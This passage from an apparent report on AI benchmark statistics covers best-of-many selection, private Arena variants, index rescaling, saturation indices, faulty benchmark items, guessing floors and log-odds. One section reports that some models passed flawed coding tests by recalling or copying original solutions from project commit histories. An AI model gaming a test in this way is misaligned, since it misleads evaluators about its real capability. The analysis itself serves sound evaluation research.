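A ceiling also can't explain a fall in the top score, though it can keep the score from rising and hide differences between strong models. If an older model scored 88%, the ceiling must be at least 88%, so a newer model that scores 81% is at least seven points below it.

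### Choosing the best of many results

Scores vary partly because models differ and partly because of luck, and the top score usually reflects both. Suppose twenty older models would each solve 80% of all possible items of some kind, and each takes a test of 200 items. The standard error of each score is 2.83 points, so by the expected-maximum formula the best of the twenty is expected to score about 80 + 1.87 × 2.83, or 85.3%. Now suppose five newer models would each solve 81%. Their standard error is 2.77 points, and their expected best score is 81 + 1.16 × 2.77, or 84.2%. The expected top score falls by about a point even though every newer model is better than every older one.

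A longer test removes most of this effect. With 2,000 items, the expected top scores are 81.7% for the older models and 82.0% for the newer ones, which is the right order. Shared luck, such as an easy set of items, also weakens the effect. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected top scores on 200 items are 83.7% for the older models and 83.3% for the newer ones.

Developers can choose which results to publish. Madaan and colleagues trained ten small language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting values of a model's parameters. Their final HumanEval scores averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. A developer who trained ten such models and published the best could expect it to score about 2.7 points above the average. On a completion version of MMLU, which has far more items, the standard deviation was only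 0.12 points, so the expected gain would be about 0.2 points.

A milder form of selection appears in many announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch announcement, reports "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among the model's reasoning-effort settings. More reasoning often helps, so part of the gain is real. But if all five of Astra's settings had a true score of 95% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and their errors were independent, the best setting would score 96.8% on average. The actual increase is likely to be smaller because the settings answer the same questions, but a competing model with only one setting would get no such increase.

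### Private variants on Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection concerns Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers could test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It identified 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before the release of Llama 4, ten private models from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. The paper also argued formally that the best of several ratings is biased upwards whenever the ratings vary by chance, even if each rating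 is unbiased.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so their difference of 17 points is only slightly more than the 15 or so expected from chance. The result still matters, because a developer exploits chance variation by choosing the better copy. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points above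 its true rating on average, while fewer than 25 points separated Arena's top four models in March 2026.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. One passage of the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from twenty. Under the expected-maximum formula, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points among the variants, so they can't both describe the same set-up. LMArena pointed out that the variance the researchers chose for their simulation determined the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. It added that the bias fades as users cast new votes after the release.

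New votes remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If old and new votes count equally, a bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes shrinks to 6.6 after another 2,000 and eventually disappears. But variants can also differ in ways that matter to voters, and a developer who picks the best one keeps that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worried that developers would instead find the model best suited to this leaderboard. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related set of prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that another AI model had judged those answers, so the result was not reliable evidence about human votes.

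In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was customised for human preference. They also said they were adding the publicly released version to the leaderboard. New votes could correct a lucky rating for the customised model, but the rating would still be for a different model from the one the public could download.

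Some of the rules have since changed. Under Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model first tested in private keeps a "preliminary" score until it has collected enough new votes after its release. A developer who publishes a score before the release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

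The policy still allows developers to test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Readers can't calculate how much of a rating is due to selection unless they know how many variants the developer tried. If one generation's leader was the best of 27 private attempts and the next was a single submission, the top rating could fall even though the newer model was better.

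### When the scale changes

Composite indices average several benchmarks, and their publishers replace benchmarks that have become too easy. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models itself, publishes one of the best-known indices. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of this index and 53 on version 4.3. The earlier figures in the table come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and the later ones come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 4.3.

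| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

All five scores fell, although none of the models had become less capable. Comparing Fable 5's 62 on the old version with Astra's 53 on the new one would show a nine-point decline, but Astra leads Fable 5 by three points on version 4.3.

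Subtracting a constant from the old scores would not fix the problem. Astra rose from fourth of the five on version 4.1.1 to a tie for first on version 4.3, and its lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from 0.3 points to 6. The change of scale also widened the spread at the top, raising the standard deviation of the five scores from 1.7 to 2.2 points.

The new components explain part of Astra's improvement. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced one test of computer work through a text terminal with a harder edition, Terminal-Bench 4.0. It counts for 10% of the index. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol 39.9%, which adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead. A new test of business software, AutomationBench-AA, counts for 5% and adds about 0.4 points. The rest of the lead comes from the other components, some of which had changed in version 4.2.

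Not every new version changes scores this much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 in August, most models moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7. Revisions can also raise scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Artificial Analysis lists Astra at 57 on this version, so the model has scored 61, 53 and 57 on three versions of the same index.

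A rating can shift without a new version number if the tasks behind it change. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. They also found that the operators had effectively retired 205 of 243 public models, only 47 of which were officially listed as retired. Retired models keep the ratings they earned on the older mix of prompts.

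The researchers simulated 2,000 contests among four models, with one type of task dominating the first half and another the second. Retiring one model at the halfway point produced a different ranking from keeping all four to the end. The simulated models had very uneven strengths, with one beating another in 90% of contests on the first type of task and 20% on the second. The result therefore shows that retiring a model can distort the ranking, but it doesn't measure the size of the distortion on Arena.

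### Different strengths

The model with the best overall performance can trail others on a particular test. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's composite index when it came out, but it did not lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 57.2% on the Exam when allowed to use tools such as web search, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Two older Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, also score above 63%. A chart of only the Exam scores of successive index leaders could therefore show a sharp decline.

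Chance doesn't explain the 7.8-point difference. With independent errors, about 300 questions would be enough to put it outside the 95% margin, and the Exam has many more. But leaving out the composite index, the table gives scores for both models on 15 capability tests, and Astra is ahead on all of them except the Exam. Its lead ranges from 0.9 points on one coding test to 12 on scientific work through a terminal and on exploiting known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI chose the tests, so 14 out of 15 probably overstates Astra's advantage, but the result still makes a general decline an unlikely explanation for the Exam score.

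The top score can fall while the average rises without any weakness in training. If a model's score on each test depends on its general ability and on a separate strength in that subject, the model with the highest general ability will sometimes lose to one that is unusually strong in the subject tested. The smaller its general lead, the more often this will happen. Specialisation also makes the leader on one test a poor guide to the typical model, so Fable 5.1's 65.0% is weak evidence of how most models of its generation would do on the Exam.

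### Declines within one model line

Successive versions from one developer make a better test because they usually share a design and a purpose. On the same 15 benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 averaged 60.7% and its successor, Fable 5.1, averaged 65.8%. The standard deviation across the benchmarks fell from 24.5 to 20.4 points. Both models scored highest on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where the score fell from 98.5% to 97.5%. A higher average with a lower top score is the pattern that the condition on means and spreads describes.

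The one-point fall in the top score is too small to distinguish from chance. For a difference of that size at that level to fall outside the 95% margin, an evaluator would need about 1,500 independent puzzles, far more than ARC-AGI-1's scored set contains. Most of the rise in the average came from tests on which Fable 5 had done badly. Fable 5 scored 21.4% on Terminal-Bench Science and 17.4% on AutomationBench, while its successor scored 52.6% and 31.4%. An average of percentages from unlike tests has no natural unit, so its five-point rise is only a rough guide to the improvement.

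Fable 5.1 also scored lower than Fable 5 on four other tests in the table, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. On DeepSWE, which tests coding agents, its score fell from 69.9% to 67.4%. Distinguishing a difference of that size from chance would take roughly 2,600 independent tasks. The largest of the four declines, from 60.9% to 58.1%, was on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. The set-up differed on that test because OpenAI substituted an answer from Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused to answer. Opus 5 scored 56.4% on its own.

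The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. In its September 9 review, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra gained six points on the main index but fell from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take about a thousand independent tasks, or about five hundred if the two models' results on each task were correlated at 0.5. Agent benchmarks are usually much smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks. OpenAI's own DeepSWE results show a rise, from 72.7% for Sol to 74.1% for Astra. Because the change is small and the two evaluators disagree about its direction, these results are not good evidence of a decline.

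Astra's improvement on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is easier to confirm, even with only 66 tasks. Its 19.2-point lead exceeds the 95% margin of about 17 points for two separate runs of that size. Artificial Analysis also ran every task three times, which should reduce the error.

Astra's loss on GDPval-AA v2, where Artificial Analysis rated it about 45 points below Sol, deserves more attention. Models taking the benchmark produce documents and other work from 44 occupations, and judges compare the results in pairs. On the usual rating scale, a 45-point gap means that Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. If the only evidence were one comparison on each of the current edition's 220 tasks, this result would be 1.9 standard errors from an even split, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ratings also use comparisons with other models, so the actual error may be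 smaller, but the review doesn't include a confidence interval.

A plausible reason for the decline is that Astra took fewer turns (rounds of acting and reading the result). It averaged 24 on each GDPval task, while Sol averaged 45 and Fable 5.1 averaged 60. A model that finishes sooner may check its work less or add less detail. This explanation fits the results of another test of long office projects, where Astra improved overall but scored lower on presentation quality. The evidence is far from conclusive, but of the declines considered here, this one is the most likely to reflect a real change from one version to the next.

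### Telling the causes apart

A change of scale can produce a large fall in the top score that has nothing to do with the models, so it is the first explanation to rule out. If the older leading model also scores lower when an evaluator reruns it on the new version of the benchmark, the change of scale accounts for at least part of the apparent decline.

When generations contain different numbers of models, comparing their top scores requires a separate correction, which doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. An evaluator can draw random groups from the larger generation, each the size of the smaller one, and average their top scores. In the invented example, the five older models scored 20, 40, 55, 60 and 90%. There are ten ways to choose three of them. The top score is 90% in six of those groups, 60% in three and 55% in one, for an average of 77.5%. The best score from a newer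 generation of three models should be compared with 77.5%, because the older 90% was the best of five. The method works only if the evaluator knows about every candidate, including those that developers tested and never published.

Retesting the two leaders on items that weren't used to choose them removes the advantage they got from luck. In the example of twenty older and five newer models, the older leader's expected score would drop from 85.3% to 80% and the newer leader's from 84.2% to 81%, reversing their order. But confirming a one-point difference would take about 12,000 items. A retest with a few hundred can reveal a large gain from luck, but not which of two similar models is better.

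If the older top-scoring model stays ahead on new items by more than chance would explain, results on other tests and on different kinds of items within the same test are needed to show how far its advantage extends. A lead in only one subject points to different strengths, while a lead across many unrelated tests would suggest that the newer model is weaker in general.

Astra may have scored lower than Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam because Fable 5.1 knows more of what the Exam asks or because the tools helped it more. The scale and the number of questions don't explain the result, and the other 14 tests make general weakness unlikely. Running both models with the same search tool, and again with no tools, would help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's table gives no Exam score for GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from it whether Astra did worse than its predecessor.

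## Score ceilings and score floors

A benchmark can separate two models only on items that one of them solves and the other doesn't. If both models solve nearly everything or nearly nothing, there are few such items, and a real difference between the models may not show in their scores. Faulty items make this worse because they can keep even a perfect model's score well below 100%.

### Saturation and stagnation

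*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest that models seem able to reach. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated. The definition of saturation doesn't use human performance, because models can score above people and still differ measurably from one another.

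A stagnated benchmark can become useful again. In slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Its scores were bunched together until a new kind of model pulled ahead. The best models now score above 97%, so the benchmark is close to saturation.

To measure how tightly the top models bunch, Akhtar and colleagues take the highest score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, and the fifth highest, *s*<sub>5</sub>, and divide the gap by its standard error:

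*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / √( [*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)] / *n*<sub>eff</sub> )

saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A value of at least 0.9 counts as "very high" saturation, at least 0.7 as "high", at least 0.3 as "moderate", at least 0.01 as "low", and anything smaller as "very low".

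The effective sample size, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, is by default the square root of the number of items. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full number would make the errors on the largest so small that they would almost never count as saturated. But the choice matters a lot. Suppose the top model scores 95% and the fifth 92% on a benchmark of 500 items.

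| Effective sample size | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (number of items ignored) | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 22.4 (the default, √500) | 7.4 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 500 (every item counts) | 1.6 points | 1.93 | 0.02 | low |

Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity on their own data. Switching from the default to the full number of items left the ranking of benchmarks largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Ignoring the number of items kept 23.3% in the same category, and using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3%. They add that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, but some must have moved further. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top and fifth scores were 99.2% and 98.2%, which gives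 an index of 0.92 by default and 0.14 with the full number of items, a drop from "very high" to "low".

The index is reasonable for ranking benchmarks but unreliable for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. Its categories also don't match the researchers' own test for telling models apart, which requires *R* to exceed 1.96. At that value the index is about 0.02, so nearly every benchmark in the "low" category fails the test. Humanity's Last Exam is in that category and fails, although its top and fifth models were 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions. That gap is almost nine ordinary standard errors, but the default method inflates the standard error, which reduces the gap to 1.2. Inflating the error may be sensible for leaderboards that mix different set-ups, but the result no longer measures the random variation that comes from the choice of questions.

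The index also leaves out the second condition for saturation. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, but that judgment is based on the scores themselves and can't be derived from the formula.

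Scores may also bunch below 100% because a task has no single right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt can resolve. The ceiling is 1 for a formal proof, because the problem statement determines which answers are correct, but lower for creative writing, because the prompt can't resolve differences in readers' tastes. Majumdar applied the saturation index to several types of benchmark and found that the maths tests with bunched scores had near-perfect top scores, while scores on most of the writing tests bunched well below the maximum. The theory predicts this pattern, but stagnating model performance would produce it too.

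### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks. They began with 190 that appeared in developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025, kept those that were frequently used and had adequate leaderboards, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin. Twenty-nine of the 60 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Akhtar and colleagues count all 29 as saturated, although some, such as LiveBench, may only have stagnated.

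The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. The trend alone wasn't statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included the other properties. The researchers suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed test, but the data can't prove this.

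The other consistent predictor was size: longer benchmarks were less saturated. This result comes partly from the formula, since a larger *n*<sub>eff</sub> gives a lower index for the same gap between models. Longer benchmarks separate models better, but the regression isn't independent evidence of that.

Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to the rate of saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for private benchmarks in general would run from 15% to 85%, so hiding the data could halve the rate without producing a detectable difference in this sample. The comparison between multiple-choice and open-ended formats was better balanced, with 28 benchmarks against 31, and also showed no meaningful difference.

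Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, which makes expert curation the most promising of the design choices. The evidence is tentative because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, and the effects of age and expert curation couldn't be fully separated. Age also explains why multilingual tests, which were 33 months old on average, looked more durable than English-only tests, which averaged 49 months.

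### How a ceiling hides differences

*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) shows a single test becoming less able to detect differences as models improve. The test, SimBench, consists of 47 planning tasks for invented users whose preferences conflict, for example over travel for work and for family. An AI judge scores from 0 to 1 how well each plan respects the preferences. Shah gave three models the same tasks with six forms of information about the user. In the reference form, the model received separate lists of preferences for each area of life and an instruction for settling conflicts between them. Shah then compared each of the other five forms with this one.

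For every comparison, Shah calculated the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time. A comparison counts as resolved if the observed difference exceeds this threshold.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score with the reference form | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| Tasks with a perfect score | 2 of 47 | 8 of 47 | 35 of 47 |
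| Comparisons resolved | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gain from adding worked examples | 0.094 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

Claude scored so high with the reference form that even a perfect alternative could have beaten it by only 0.046, so the ceiling concealed differences among the better forms. It didn't shrink the largest contrast, which was between the reference form and no information. The reference form added 0.357 for Llama and 0.418 for Claude, which had plenty of room to improve because it scored only 0.535 without information.

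A stronger model might also gain less from worked examples because it doesn't need them. To check this, Shah looked for the same pattern within the models. The examples raised scores by 0.061 on tasks with more room for improvement and by 0.022 on tasks with less, which supports the ceiling explanation, though the correlation was weak (0.24). The scores themselves are also in doubt, because the AI judge agreed only moderately with a second one. Shah proposes using harder tasks, because more tasks of the same difficulty would mostly add items that Claude already solves.

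Score ceilings also limit comparisons between generations. If an older model has perfect scores on 35 of 47 tasks, a newer one can outscore it only on the remaining 12.

### Faulty items and the effective ceiling

A benchmark's ceiling is 100% only if every item has a correct answer and the scoring code accepts it. The effective ceiling is the highest score that correct work can reach. If the scoring code rejects correct answers on a share *f* of the items, the effective ceiling is 1 − *f*.

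The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects and runs hidden tests on the code it writes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Excluding all 82 flawed problems leaves 418 without a known flaw, which implies a ceiling of 83.6%.

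In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but it later withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

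The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the final figure as 42%. Of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI revised 123 and removed five, so 43% were faulty. Of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier, it revised 12 and removed seven, or 38%.

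| Benchmark | Items | Faulty | Implied ceiling | Best score reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agent-assisted review | 731 | 200 | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers' review | 731 | 249 | 65.9% | 80.3% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original version | 300 | 128 | 57.3% | 50% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original version | 50 | 19 | 62.0% | 38% |

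The FrontierMath scores are for GPT-5.4 Pro and come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If the model solved none of the faulty problems, it solved about 87% of the sound ones in Tiers 1–3 and 61% in Tier 4. The lower tiers were therefore much closer to saturation than a score of 50% suggests. Some of the corrected errors may have been harmless. If a third of the problems were faulty, as estimated in May, the ceiling for the whole set would be about 67%.

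Correcting the errors also raised the ceiling, which had been perhaps 62% for correct work. OpenAI's launch announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, about 37 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's 61% on the sound problems. This is a fairer comparison than the 60-point rise from the older model's score on the uncorrected version.

Faulty items tend to hide the lead of the strongest models, because those models are the most likely to solve the items once they are fixed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier repair, in January 2026, of two problems worth about two points each. After the repair, GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved both problems, GPT-5 Pro and two other GPT-5.2 settings each solved one, and the other models Epoch checked solved neither.

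Auditors can arrive at quite different ceilings. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were invalid, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95%, whereas OpenAI's figure for invalid problems was 16%. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15 to 24% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks unsolvable, which implies a ceiling of 76 to 85%. These estimates depend heavily on how much an auditor expects a competent programmer to guess about what a project's maintainers wanted.

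### Scores above the effective ceiling

The best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is higher than both ceilings implied by OpenAI's audit. The model with that score passed about 587 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it also passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

One reason is that some faulty items can still be passed. OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes some whose tests are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put about 30 tasks in this group and the engineers about 69. Counting those as passable raises the two implied ceilings to roughly 77% and 75%, but at least 26 or 36 passes remain unexplained.

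A model can also pass an overly strict test if it knows or guesses what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories, and that Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings for that reason.

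If a model passes a share *g* of the faulty items, the highest score it can reach is

(1 − *f*) + *f* × *g*.

For SWE-bench Verified, *f* is 16.4%. If the 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82 flawed ones, *g* is 38% and the practical ceiling rises from 83.6% to 89.8%. Models with the same score can then differ in how many sound problems they solved. A model that scored 80.9% would have solved 97% of the sound problems if it passed none of the flawed ones, but only 89% if it passed 31 of them.

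Memorized solutions to flawed problems can reverse a comparison between generations. Suppose an older model solves 370 of the 418 sound problems and, from memory, 40 of the flawed ones, for a score of 82%. A newer model trained without those solutions solves 395 sound problems and five flawed ones, for a score of 80%. The top score falls by two points even though the newer model is better at what the benchmark was meant to measure.

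The audits are better at finding items that keep scores down than items that push them up. OpenAI looked only at the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed, so it had little chance of finding tests that accept bad code. Epoch AI warns that code can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, which would make the reported scores too high.

### Guessing and the floor

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its score is *s* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *k*, where *c* is the chance of a correct guess. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

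*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, when the test came out, and Akhtar and colleagues list Grok 4 at 87.7%. Random guessing would score 25% on average, and correcting for it lowers the two scores to 18% and 84%. The raw score a little more than doubled, but the estimated share of questions the model could answer without guessing grew more than fourfold. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out two options will guess better than chance, and one that tends to pick a tempting wrong answer will do worse.

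Chance also makes scores near the floor hard to interpret. On 198 questions, a blind guesser's score has a standard error of about 3 points, so 95% of guessers would score between 19 and 31%. The best of twenty guessers would score nearly 31% on average, so a developer who tries many small models on such a test will probably find one that seems to do better than guessing.

Tests with open-ended answers have a floor near zero, but a model that scores zero may still have some ability. If its true success rate is *p*, it fails all *n* independent items with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. GPT-3 solved none of HumanEval's 164 problems, so its success rate on similar problems could have been as high as 1.8%.

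*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides a current example of a score floor. It contains 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, so guessing doesn't help. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Those solutions are mathematical results in their own right, but a model that solved none could still have a true solve rate of up to 4.4% on similar problems, so a score of zero wouldn't show that it was worse than Astra.

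### The dispute over sudden abilities

Scores sometimes jump when models rise above the floor. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them.

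Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. Its expected score is *p*<sup>10</sup>. As *p* rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90%, the expected score goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35%. On a test with 100 items, a model with *p* = 50% would score zero about nine times in ten.

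"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. When arithmetic answers could earn partial credit, performance improved smoothly as models got larger. Testing on more arithmetic problems also showed that small models' accuracy was above the floor.

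Wei answered in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for a sum has little use for one that is nearly right. A smooth measure also helps with prediction only if researchers can translate it into the score they care about. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found this translation hard for multiple-choice tests, because a model's accuracy depends on how much probability it gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one.

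Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) defended a version of emergence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring rules. The scoring rule therefore accounts for many of the jumps in the original collection, but probably not all.

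A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score from one model generation to the next is weak evidence that the underlying skill changed suddenly. The rise can still matter a great deal in practice, because a program that is 90% correct may not run.

### Log-odds

Percentage points treat a rise from 1 to 2% as small and a rise from 50 to 67% as large. In one sense they are the same step. At 1% a model has one success for every 99 failures, and at 2% it has two for every 98, so its odds of success have about doubled. At 50% the odds are one to one, and at 67% they are about two to one. The natural logarithm of the odds,

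log-odds = ln( *s* / (1 − *s*) ),

rises by about 0.7 in both cases. It is zero at a score of 50% and has no upper or lower limit.

Log-odds help to show whether scores have bunched because of the ceiling. In the invented example of five older and five newer models, the standard deviation halved in percentage points and also fell by about half in log-odds, from 1.18 to 0.58, so the ceiling wasn't responsible. In Gould's fielding averages, the gap between the five best fielders and the league average shrank by about three quarters in percentage points but grew from 1.17 to 1.97 in log-odds. Whether the spread has narrowed can therefore depend on the scale when scores are near 100%, for benchmarks as well as for fielding.

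Converting scores to log-odds doesn't always make recent progress look faster. On HumanEval, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on both the raw and log-odds scales. In log-odds units, the first step was at least 4.7, based on the 1.8% upper bound for GPT-3's true rate, and the second was 1.9.

Scores of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite log-odds, and the log-odds of scores close to these bounds are unreliable. For a score *s* on *n* items, the standard error in log-odds is roughly 1/√(*n* × *s*(1 − *s*)). This error is smallest at 50% and grows towards the bounds, whereas the error in percentage points shrinks. With 164 items, the log-odds error is 0.16 at a score of 50% and 0.78 at 99%.

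The formula also assumes a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%. With other limits, it becomes ln((*s* − floor)/(ceiling − *s*)), and the result can depend heavily on the ceiling. OpenAI noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On this scale, the increase is 0.35 with a ceiling of 100%, 0.58 with a ceiling of 90%, and 1.25 with the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. The apparent slowdown could be rapid progress towards a low ceiling, or models could be remembering more of the answers.

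Equal steps in log-odds do not necessarily represent equal improvements in a model. They would if all items were equally difficult and a given improvement multiplied the odds of success on each by the same factor. Real items vary in difficulty, so estimates of latent ability, an unobserved number for each model, also account for the difficulty of each item.

### ARC-AGI-3, from floor to ceiling

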